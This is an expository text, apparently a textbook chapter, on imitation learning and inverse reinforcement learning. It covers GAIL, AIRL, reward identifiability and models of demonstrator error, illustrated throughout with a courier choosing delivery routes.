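Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also lets the learner act during training, but it needs no further advice from the demonstrator. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derives the method by showing that running maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward and then optimising the recovered reward gives the policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The reward is a set of Lagrange multipliers that serve only to enforce this match, so there is little reason to compute it if a matching policy is all one wants.

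Exact matching doesn't work on real data, because a finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. GAIL therefore measures the mismatch with a *discriminator*, a neural network D(s,a) that estimates the probability that a given pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

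where E_π averages over the learner's pairs, E_E averages over the demonstrator's, and H is causal entropy with a weight λ (which Ho and Ermon set to zero for nearly all their tests). Training alternates between improving D as a classifier and improving π by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward.

To see why this matches occupancy measures, hold the policy fixed. Write d_π and d_E for the two occupancy measures, scaled to sum to one. The best possible discriminator is

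D(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / (d_π(s,a) + d_E(s,a)).

Substituting the optimal D back turns the first two terms into a constant plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. A policy that minimises those terms therefore has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator. If the learner drifts into unfamiliar streets, it produces pairs that D easily recognises as the learner's and receives a low reward, so it learns to stay on the demonstrator's roads or return to them.

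The courier example also shows what happens to the reward. Start with a learner that picks routes at random:

| Route | Courier's share | Learner's share at start | D at start | Reward at start | D at end | Reward at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B | 70% | 33% | 0.32 | 1.13 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| C | 10% | 33% | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

At the start, B earns the highest reward and the learner shifts towards it. Once the learner's shares equal the courier's, even the best discriminator cannot distinguish their routes, so D is 0.5 everywhere and every route earns the same reward. A planner given this final reward would have no reason to choose one route over another, with or without roadworks. For this reason, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) does not count GAIL as an IRL method.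 Like feature matching, GAIL copies the courier's mistakes, which *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) describes as a weakness of the method.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks. On a three-dimensional humanoid, cloning never got more than 60 per cent of the way from random behaviour to the demonstrator's score, while GAIL reached the demonstrator's score with every size of dataset they tried. Cloning did better on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target, because it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the demonstrators from the true reward, whereas cloning needs none.

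### Keeping a reward that transfers

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, changes the form of the discriminator so that a usable reward survives training. Its discriminator estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator (the reverse of GAIL's convention) and has the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the learner's known action probability, so only the function f needs training. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The first term is the learned reward and the second is an entropy bonus for keeping choices spread out.

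When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again ½ everywhere. But D now equals ½ only when exp f(s,a) equals the demonstrator's own action probability, so f doesn't become constant. In the courier's case, f settles at −1.61 for A, −0.36 for B and −2.30 for C, which are the logarithms of her route shares.

That is a valid reward, but a poor one to carry elsewhere. It records how good each action was *on the old map*, given everything that followed from it there. After the roadworks it still ranks B first. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the environment's dynamics, and to disentangle it they split f into parts:

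f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The function h can absorb the long-run value of being in each state, which depends on the map. The function g sees only the current state, and it is the part one keeps. Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the true value function plus a constant. The proof needs a deterministic environment, a true reward that depends only on the state, and dynamics that link all the states together.

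Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains. The condition that such chains connect all states can fail in ordinary settings. For example, a piece that must move one square horizontally or vertically on a chessboard every turn always changes colour, so no chain links black squares to white ones. An algorithm could then add a bonus for standing on black without changing the best behaviour. If the rules later let the piece stay put, that bonus could change the best behaviour.

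Requiring reward to depend only on the state also restricts which rewards can be expressed. In the courier's one-decision problem, minutes and tolls depend on the route she picks, so a function of the state alone cannot represent them. Including them would require reformulating the problem so that each street is a state with its own delay and toll.

#### The transfer experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant and gave optimal behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered an entangled reward and did only slightly better than random choice after the change.

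In one continuous-control task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall was moved between training and testing. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The action-dependent rewards and the copied policy sent the point along its old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the test then disabled and shrank its two front legs. Mean scores over five runs were:

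| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward, optimised afresh | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward, optimised afresh | 130.3 |
| Policy copied by GAIL before the change | −58.8 |
| Reward from an earlier adversarial method, state-only | −43.4 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. The alternatives failed to move it forward at all. The learned reward was therefore still useful in the new body when the copied policy was not, though it worked far less well than the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours AIRL, because policy transfer means using the GAIL policy in the new body without further training, whereas in practice an engineer could collect new demonstrations.

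AIRL had no consistent advantage over GAIL when the environment stayed the same after training. Given 50 demonstrations on standard tasks, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,239 on the intact ant against GAIL's 1,359, and 1,840 on a running "half-cheetah" against GAIL's 1,643. The state-only restriction that makes transfer possible reduced AIRL's half-cheetah score to 892.

These early results cover only a few simulated bodies, and later results were mixed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites several studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. It attributes the failures to unstable training rather than AIRL's design, and recommends one reinforcement learning algorithm for recovering the reward and another for using it in the new environment. Part of its argument models an unknown environment as a randomly drawn table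 of transition probabilities, in which almost any state can lead to almost any other in one step. Street maps and robot bodies aren't like that, so I put more weight on the reported failures than on the theoretical argument.

### Choosing between a copy and a reward

The best reason to recover a reward is that the learner will work with a different map, body or set of options, as with the disabled ant. A copied policy doesn't specify what to do under those new conditions, but a reward might.

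A reward also lets a planner do better than the demonstrator. The courier's ten trips are worth −4.28 on average to a money-saver, and a copy of her behaviour scores the same. A planner that optimises the fitted weights takes B every time and scores −3.8. Methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations develop this idea much further. But optimisation also amplifies errors in the reward. Maximum entropy IRL concluded that the courier with the outdated satnav likes long drives, because the satnav sent her down C nine times out of ten. A copy of her still takes B on one trip in ten, whereas a planner with the inferred reward always takes C and would choose even longer routes on a bigger map. When the demonstrator has a systematic bias, copying limits the damage to roughly what she already does.

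People can inspect a reward before anything acts on it. A price of 25 cents a minute is easy to check with the courier, and Fu and colleagues could plot their learned reward over the floor of the maze. This benefit shrinks as rewards become more complex. People can't read a neural network with millions of weights the way they read a price, although they can still test it on chosen cases.

Cloning needs no simulator or practice runs, and it avoids the repeated planning that makes most IRL methods slow. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists heavy computation as AIRL's main drawback. For a short task in a stable setting with plenty of good demonstrations, I see little reason to use IRL. For a long task in a stable setting, compounding error is a reason to let the learner practise, but GAIL or DAgger can deal with that without recovering a reward.

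### Learning from written demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on answers written by people, is behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and training raises the probability of each token the writer chose. The transition rule just adds the chosen token to the end of the text.

A language model always adds each new word to the end of the existing text, whatever the prompt. The strongest argument for AIRL, that its reward can remain useful when the effects of actions change, therefore has no direct counterpart here. A reward fitted to written demonstrations would have to be useful in some other way, for example by scoring whole answers to prompts that no person has answered.

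Compounding error, however, carries over directly to language models. In training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. Ross and colleagues cite a worst-case construction by Matti Kääriäinen for this kind of sequence prediction. A predictor that errs once in a thousand steps when it sees the correct previous output makes about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000 when it sees its own. Errors usually compound much less in real text, since a clumsy word rarely ruins every later sentence. In Ross and colleagues' test of letter-by-letter handwriting recognition, a classifier trained with correct previous letters got 83.6 per cent of characters right, and DAgger raised this to 85.5 per cent. The problem was mild there because the previous letter was only a small part of the classifier's input, whereas most of a language model's input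 can be its own text by late in a long answer.

#### When the learner may give several answers

Another problem with written demonstrations is that a dataset may hold only one answer per prompt, and that answer may not be very good. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) ask how many such demonstrations a learner needs if it can return k answers and only the best one counts. Programmers already evaluate code-writing models this way, by checking whether any of several attempts works.

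In this model, each demonstration is a prompt with one answer from a demonstrator of unknown quality. The learner is given a finite list of N candidate rewards, each of which scores answers from 0 to 1, but it is never told which is the true one and gets no feedback on its own answers. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score of its best answer is at most ε below that of the demonstrator's single answer. Each whole answer counts as one action, so errors can't compound across steps.

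With one answer, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is of order

(log N + log(1/δ)) / ε².

With any k of two or more, it falls to order

(log N / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The change from ε² to ε matters most. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that can give only one answer must work out which is more common in the data. Detecting a bias of that size takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, or roughly 10,000 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. A learner that can give two answers doesn't need to detect the bias, because it can give both.

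This gain exists because demonstrators are imperfect. If the demonstrator is optimal, a single answer needs only order 1/ε demonstrations, and the 1/ε² term grows in proportion to how far she falls short of optimal. Increasing k, the number of answers, reduces the number of demonstrations further, by an amount that depends on log k. With 1,000 candidate rewards, ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, Chakraborty and Ma's explicit guarantee requires about 3,990 demonstrations for two answers and 1,750 for sixteen. If the learner must match the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once, the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains, but the extra benefit of a larger k can disappear when ε is small.

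Their algorithm falls somewhere between copying and IRL. It keeps a weight on every candidate reward (strictly, a separate weight for each of several score levels an answer might reach under that reward). It picks answers one at a time, choosing each to score well under heavily weighted candidates where the earlier answers scored poorly. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it raises the weight of candidates under which the demonstrator did better and lowers the weight of those under which the algorithm did better. No weight reaches zero, so one bad demonstration cannot rule out the true reward, whereas it can for an observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal. The algorithm also never has to decide which reward is the true one.

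The result is purely theoretical, and its assumptions are demanding. It requires a short list of candidate rewards that is sure to include the right one, which nobody has for "a good answer", and an exact search over all possible answers. The comparison also favours the learner, which gets k attempts to the demonstrator's one. Most importantly, someone has to pick out the best answer afterwards. Tests can often do this for code, but a reader who receives two conflicting answers to a medical question still needs to know which is right, and the algorithm has not learned a reward she could use to decide.

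## Why does the same behaviour fit many different rewards?

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, an observer may be left with more than one possible reward. This is called *partial identifiability*. A courier who always picks her best route, and always takes A, fits every w from 3/8 to 1, so she might value a minute at 70 cents or at 40 euros. Watching her for another year won't help, because a courier with any w in that range would make the same trips. If the reward can take any form, a reward of zero for everything fits too. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people can do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer should expect some ambiguity whatever the algorithm.

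### Changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Some of the ambiguity is only about the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change an optimal courier's choices. A Boltzmann-rational courier responds to beta times Q, so her choice probabilities stay the same if the rewards double and beta halves. An observer who knows beta can recover the scale from how often she makes mistakes. If beta is 1 and she takes A on 86 per cent of trips and B on 14 per cent, the log of the odds is 1.8. This must equal 8w − 3, so w is 0.6. An optimal courier who always took A would have shown only that w is at least 3/8.

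Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as long as the process never ends or every course of action takes the same number of steps. Otherwise, a bonus per step makes longer courses of action more attractive.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a less obvious change. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task has ended, and replace the reward with

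r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The return from a state s therefore falls by Φ(s) whatever the demonstrator does next, so Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every action. The gaps between actions stay the same, and so do the choices of optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

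For example, suppose route B passes through a roundabout, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the roundabout and zero elsewhere. The shaped reward adds 9 when the courier reaches the roundabout and subtracts 10 when she leaves it. The penalty comes one step later, so from the depot it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the bonus. An observer who took this reward literally would think that she likes arriving at roundabouts and dislikes leaving them, but would still predict her trips perfectly.

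Behaviour also reveals little about places the demonstrator never goes. If an optimal courier always takes route A, the rewards on the side streets off route C could be almost anything that doesn't make a detour worthwhile. But a Boltzmann-rational courier eventually tries every road she can reach. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unvisited states add ambiguity for her only if she could not have reached them.

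Features that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose every route burns a tenth of a litre of petrol per minute. Then a weight of −0.2 per minute gives each route exactly the same reward as a weight of −2 per litre. The courier may want to save petrol and arrive early as a side effect, or the other way round, and an observer can't tell which from any number of trips on this map. A steep short cut with the same toll as A could reveal the answer if it took 8 minutes and burned 2 litres, because only a courier who cares about time would prefer it to A. A theorem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, what an observer can learn depends on which differences in features the available trajectories can produce. If one environment doesn't produce all the differences that matter to the reward, ambiguity remains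 even with unlimited ideal feedback. The paper found this dependence on layout across 200 randomly generated layouts.

### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains when the demonstrator is *entropy-regularised*, meaning that she maximises her expected return plus λ times the causal entropy of her choices. Maximum causal entropy IRL assumes this kind of demonstrator, with λ equal to 1/beta. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that gives each state a number. Then exactly one reward makes π her best policy and v her value function:

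r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

To check this, we add the discounted value of the next state to both sides, which gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The value of a state for this demonstrator is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which equals v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the last term is zero and the value is v(s), as claimed. Her action probabilities are exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which equals π(a|s).

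A map with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. The 100 numbers it doesn't supply are the values v, one for each state.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s). This describes someone with nothing to gain from the future, who chooses each action as often as she does because of how much she likes it for its own sake. Other choices of v describe someone who behaves identically but puts up with unpleasant actions because of where they lead. Cao and colleagues consider this the fundamental challenge of IRL, since behaviour reflects both immediate rewards and the value of later states, and the observer has to separate them.

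The terms in v are again potential shaping, with Φ = −v and an average over next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and movements of a robot arm. In a fixed environment, the only changes that preserve an entropy-regularised demonstrator's behaviour are potential shaping and changes to the reward in states she has zero probability of reaching.

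### What a second environment adds

Suppose the courier can drive straight to the customer or stop at a bakery first and deliver from there. Her discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, and she stops on 69 per cent of trips, so the log of the odds of stopping is 0.8. This equals the immediate reward for stopping, relative to driving straight on, plus 0.9 times the value of being at the bakery. The total is 0.8 whether she enjoys the stop itself (0.8 now and nothing later), slightly dislikes it but gains something afterwards (−0.1 now and 1 later), or dislikes it a lot but gains more (−1 now and 2 later).

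A colleague with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.4 stops on 57 per cent of trips, so her log odds of stopping are 0.3. The two couriers' log odds differ by 0.5, which must come from the difference of 0.5 between their discount factors. Being at the bakery is therefore worth 1, and the stop itself is worth −0.1.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. They call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

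u(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) u(s′) = ũ(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) ũ(s′) for all s and a

has no solution unless u or ũ is constant. Here γ and p belong to one environment, and γ̃ and p̃ to the other. If the same reward produced the behaviour in both, the observer can equate the two formulas for it and solve for the two value functions. Any two solutions differ by some u and ũ that satisfy the equation above, so in value-distinguishing environments the reward is certain up to a constant. For the 100-state map there are 400 equations and only 200 unknowns, which is why two environments usually suffice if actions have sufficiently different effects in them.

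The environments also need to differ enough to be useful in practice. If the two couriers' discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in either courier's log odds would shift the estimated value of the bakery by 1. A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. At the last step, the only future reward is a final payoff that the observer already knows, so choices there show the relative immediate rewards of the available actions. Earlier choices can then show how the states compare. Cao and colleagues show that a known deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the demonstrator can reach every state in the same number of steps, and her actions vary enough in where they take her.

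When demonstrations are hard to collect, it helps to choose the environments carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next, for example by changing the friction of an object that a robot has to move. The learner first tries every available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward weights. It then estimates how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to changes in those weights. An environment is most informative if its best policy depends on weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, so the learner chooses that environment next. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward. They assume that the reward is linear in known features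 and that the observer knows the expert's λ. If that λ is wrong, their guarantee on transfer weakens in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a source of data as a function f, where f(r) is the data that reward r would produce, and a use as another function g, where g(r) is whatever the learner wants to compute from r. They then list the changes to the reward that leave each function's output the same. The ambiguity is harmless if

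f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂),

because any reward that fits the data then leads to the same result.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known beta | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
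| Trips by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | The same changes, and any change to rewards she cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trips | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of pieces of trips | Changes to impossible transitions, positive scaling and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order |

The noisy comparisons come from a person whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula. They provide more information than perfect comparisons, because how often the person errs shows how much better one trip is than another.

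Most of this ambiguity is harmless when the reward is used to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Neither potential shaping nor moving reward between outcomes changes which actions are optimal. For the courier who always takes A, the observer can pick any w above 3/8 and a planner will still take A. The ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons is an exception, because the comparisons can show that a courier prefers an open road to a slow road and a slow road to a closed bridge, but not whether she would risk the bridge.

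Inferring the zero reward can do harm, because it makes every route equally good. Skalse and colleagues exclude it by assuming that an optimal demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Under this assumption, the courier would use all three routes if they were equally good to her. An observer who can't make this assumption has to rule out the zero reward some other way.

### When it matters

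Suppose the toll on A rises from 4 euros to 8. A courier with w above 7/12 will keep taking A, and one with w below 7/12 will switch to B. Both fit her old trips. This ambiguity was harmless under the old toll, but now the route she should take depends on which side of 7/12 her w lies.

The courier with the drawbridge is a harder case. She gets 0 when the bridge is down and −6 when it is up, so at even odds the bridge road averages −3, the same as her safe road. A courier with the opposite taste, who gets −6 when the bridge is down and 0 when it is up, also averages −3 and makes the same choices. If the bridge is later down 90 per cent of the time, the bridge road is worth −0.6 to the first courier and −5.4 to the second. Other pairs of rewards that average −3 at even odds could give the road any value at the new odds.

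Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen simultaneously for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. For any choice of average rewards for these state-action pairs in the new environment, there is a single reward function that produces all of them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. They conclude that data of this kind are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer.

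This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that two environments are usually enough, because they assume that reward depends only on the state and action, while Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state. In the bridge example, a second schedule gives a second equation, which is enough to solve for the two unknown outcomes. An action with ten possible outcomes would need ten suitable schedules. The better assumption depends on the task, but people care about how things turn out, so a reward that ignores outcomes needs some justification.

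A yes-or-no test also treats small and large errors alike. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead measures how much a choice could lose under the worst reward that fits the observed behaviour. After the toll rise, always taking A loses at most 2.5 units of reward per trip (if w is 3/8), while always taking B loses up to 5 (if w is 1).

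### Demonstrators who discount differently

All of these results assume that the demonstrator weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Behavioural scientists often find that *hyperbolic* discounting, which weights it by 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1. A person gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 one step after that. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

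So her reward alone doesn't determine what she does. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naïve* one buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees this, so she doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate build a Boltzmann-style model of each and ask what an observer could learn if the model and the discount function were exactly right.

A person's behaviour alone usually can't determine what they would do with time-consistent preferences, which only exponential discounting guarantees. For any true reward, some other reward produces exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds in nearly every environment, unless the exponential discount factor γ equals the person's own discount for a single step.

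Shaping that doesn't affect behaviour under one way of discounting can change it under another. In the roundabout example, the payment of 9 and the charge of 10 one step later cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At a factor of 0.5, the charge is worth only 5 from the depot, so a planner gains 4 by visiting the roundabout.

### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

An observer can also keep every reward that fits. For an optimal demonstrator, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the *feasible reward set* as all the rewards, within fixed bounds, under which no action is ever better than carrying on as she does. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the idea back to Ng and Russell, who used it without naming it. Metelli and colleagues work with tasks of fixed length. With discounting, the rewards in the set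 have the form

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) − A(s,a),

where v is again any function of the state. The penalty A(s,a) is zero for actions she takes and can be any number from zero upwards for the others. In Cao and colleagues' formula, λ log π(a|s) takes the place of the penalty, so the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it is. An optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes, and the size of the penalty remains unknown. (Imperfect demonstrators have feasible sets too, of a different shape.)

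Metelli and colleagues show that small errors in estimating the environment and the policy cause only small errors in this set. This no longer holds if the reward is restricted to depend only on the state. Suppose a courier picks a street where she can park 50.1 per cent of the time over one where she can park 50 per cent of the time. If her reward depends only on whether she parks, she must prefer parking. An observer who estimates the first probability as 49.9 per cent would conclude that she prefers not to park. AIRL's proof that a reward can transfer relies on the same restriction, which can make the inferred reward sensitive to small estimation errors.

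A planner usually needs one reward, and Lazzati and Metelli object that most algorithms choose arbitrarily among the rewards that fit the behaviour and treat their choice as the true one. For the courier who always took A, a planner using w = 0.4 would send her down B after the toll rise, while Ng and Russell's margin criterion selects w = 1, which keeps her on A.

The planner can also average the rewards. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of rewards is optimal for their average. If every w from 3/8 to 1 is equally likely, the average w is 11/16 and the planner takes A.

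The result depends on what "equally likely" means. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any trips, A already has a 5/8 chance of being the courier's best route, B has 3/8 and C has none. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the usual uniform prior over bounded rewards can also favour some policies over others. They replace it with bounds on the value function and on the penalties, chosen so that every deterministic policy gets the same share of the rewards. They then compute the *centroid*, the average of the feasible rewards within those bounds.

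In the formulas above, the terms in v average to zero because the bounds treat positive and negative v alike. For an optimal demonstrator, the penalties average to a constant, and after rescaling, the centroid is 1 for each action she took and 0 for the other actions in the states she visited. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, the centroid is log π(a|s). If the behavioural model is right, then in the original environment a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward.

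In a new environment the centroid mostly repeats old actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction after the demonstrations. It produced behaviour similar to that of a policy built to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure as closely as possible. For the courier's ten logged trips, the centroid equals the reward AIRL learned without its state-only restriction, so it still ranks B first after the roadworks.

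The maximum entropy weights still worked with the same roadworks because the observer had assumed that only minutes and tolls matter. That assumption didn't come from the trips. Without it, averaging over every reward that fits the trips gives a reward little better than a copy of her habits.

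## How can the demonstrator's mistakes be modelled?

The results on ambiguity assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator errs. With real people, the observer has to make an assumption about their errors, and it can matter as much as the data. Some mistakes are random and average out over a long log. If the courier misses a turning on Monday, for example, she is no more likely to miss it on Tuesday. Other mistakes are systematic, and a longer log does not average them out. If she is wrong about a toll, she will make the same mistake every morning.

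### One bad trip

With beta at 1, the courier's four trips on A favoured the time-saver (w = 0.6) over the money-saver (w = 0.2) by about 534 to 1, and one trip on C cut that to about 1.9 to 1. If she is in a hurry and took C only because she missed a turning, that one mistake has cancelled almost all the evidence from her four good choices.

This happens because the Boltzmann formula makes a mistake exponentially rarer as the lost reward grows, and a time-saver loses far more by taking C than a money-saver does. A single trip on A can't be as strong evidence, because the money-saver takes A on 18 per cent of days, so even a time-saver who always took A would be only 5.6 times as likely to take it.

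Beta sets how strongly the observer reads each trip:

| Beta | Four trips on A favour the time-saver by | One trip on C favours the money-saver by | All five trips favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | the time-saver, 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 48 to 1 | 14 to 1 | the time-saver, 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 534 to 1 | 279 to 1 | the time-saver, 1.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 89,000 to 1 | 104,000 to 1 | the money-saver, 1.2 to 1 |

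A higher beta makes the observer treat every trip as more deliberate, including the one with the wrong turn. Once beta passes about 1.7, the same five trips favour the money-saver.

The inference also depends on the kind of error. If she instead picks a route at random on the one day in twenty when she is distracted, and takes her best route on the others, a trip on C doesn't favour either hypothesis. Each trip on A favours the time-saver by 58 to 1, because the money-saver would take A only when distracted. Four trips on A favour the time-saver by more than 11 million to 1.

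The exponential form needs a justification, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports one. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Among the distributions that fit this, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy, and the average shortfall determines beta. For example, a time-saver with beta = 1 loses 0.26 units per trip on average. This is a good argument when the observer knows nothing else about the errors, but it gives no reason to expect a distracted driver's errors to follow the formula.

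*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the formula from axioms instead. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, implies that the odds of A against B stay the same whether or not C is open. This is easy to doubt, because if the courier takes C only when she mistakes it for B, closing C would send all those trips to B and none to A.

### Why beta and the size of the reward come as a package

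Choices depend only on the product of beta and the reward, as Rawat and Rust's version of the Boltzmann formula shows, so we cannot estimate the two separately from a log of trips. If weights of −0.6 per minute and −0.4 per euro fit the log, the courier may have those weights and a beta of 1, or she may care more about both time and money, with weights of −1.2 and −0.8, but choose less reliably, with a beta of 0.5.

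The formula for the courier's reward makes this problem easy to miss because its two weights must sum to one. The log determines beta only because that convention fixes the reward's units.

The scale doesn't affect her best route, but it matters when the observer combines two sources of evidence. Suppose the courier also picks the better trip from pairs of finished trips, and her choices fit weights of −1.8 and −1.2. If she has the same reward in mind for both tasks, she is three times as reliable at comparing trips as at driving them, and the observer should weight her answers accordingly. The data still give only the ratio of the two betas. To find either beta, the observer needs some choices for which the reward is already known.

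### Fitting beta to each type of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, get such choices by giving people a reward and asking them to act on it. Earlier work had usually either left beta out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues study three kinds, in which a person demonstrates a task, compares two trajectories, or watches a robot's planned trajectory and chooses when to stop it. They model each as a Boltzmann choice from a different list of options (actions, two trajectories, or stopping times), and each can have its own beta.

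If r′ is the reward the person was given and c is the option they chose, the fitted beta is the value that maximises

β r′(c) − log Σ exp(β r′(c′)),

summed over their choices, where c′ runs over the options on the list. For example, ask the courier to drive as though a minute were worth 1.50 euros, which is w = 0.6. Suppose she takes A seven times and B three times, so that she loses 0.54 units per trip on average. The fitted beta is about 0.57, the value at which the model predicts the same average loss.

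In simulations on small grids whose rewards depended on the colours of the cells, Ghosal and colleagues fitted beta from four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. They measured regret, the true reward lost by a planner that optimises the average inferred reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting beta gave much lower regret than setting it to 1, and about the same regret as using the true value.

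#### Guessing too high is worse than guessing too low

The errors were lopsided. Overestimating beta did a lot of damage and underestimating it did much less. Part of the explanation is simple. If the person makes a mistake, the probability that the model gives this choice under the true reward is at most

exp(−β̂ × the cost of the mistake),

where β̂ is the beta that the observer assumes. For a time-saver's trip on C, this is 0.0004 when β̂ is 1 and 0.0000002 when it is 2. A high β̂ also concentrates the observer's belief on a few rewards, so the observer becomes sure of whatever the mistake suggests.

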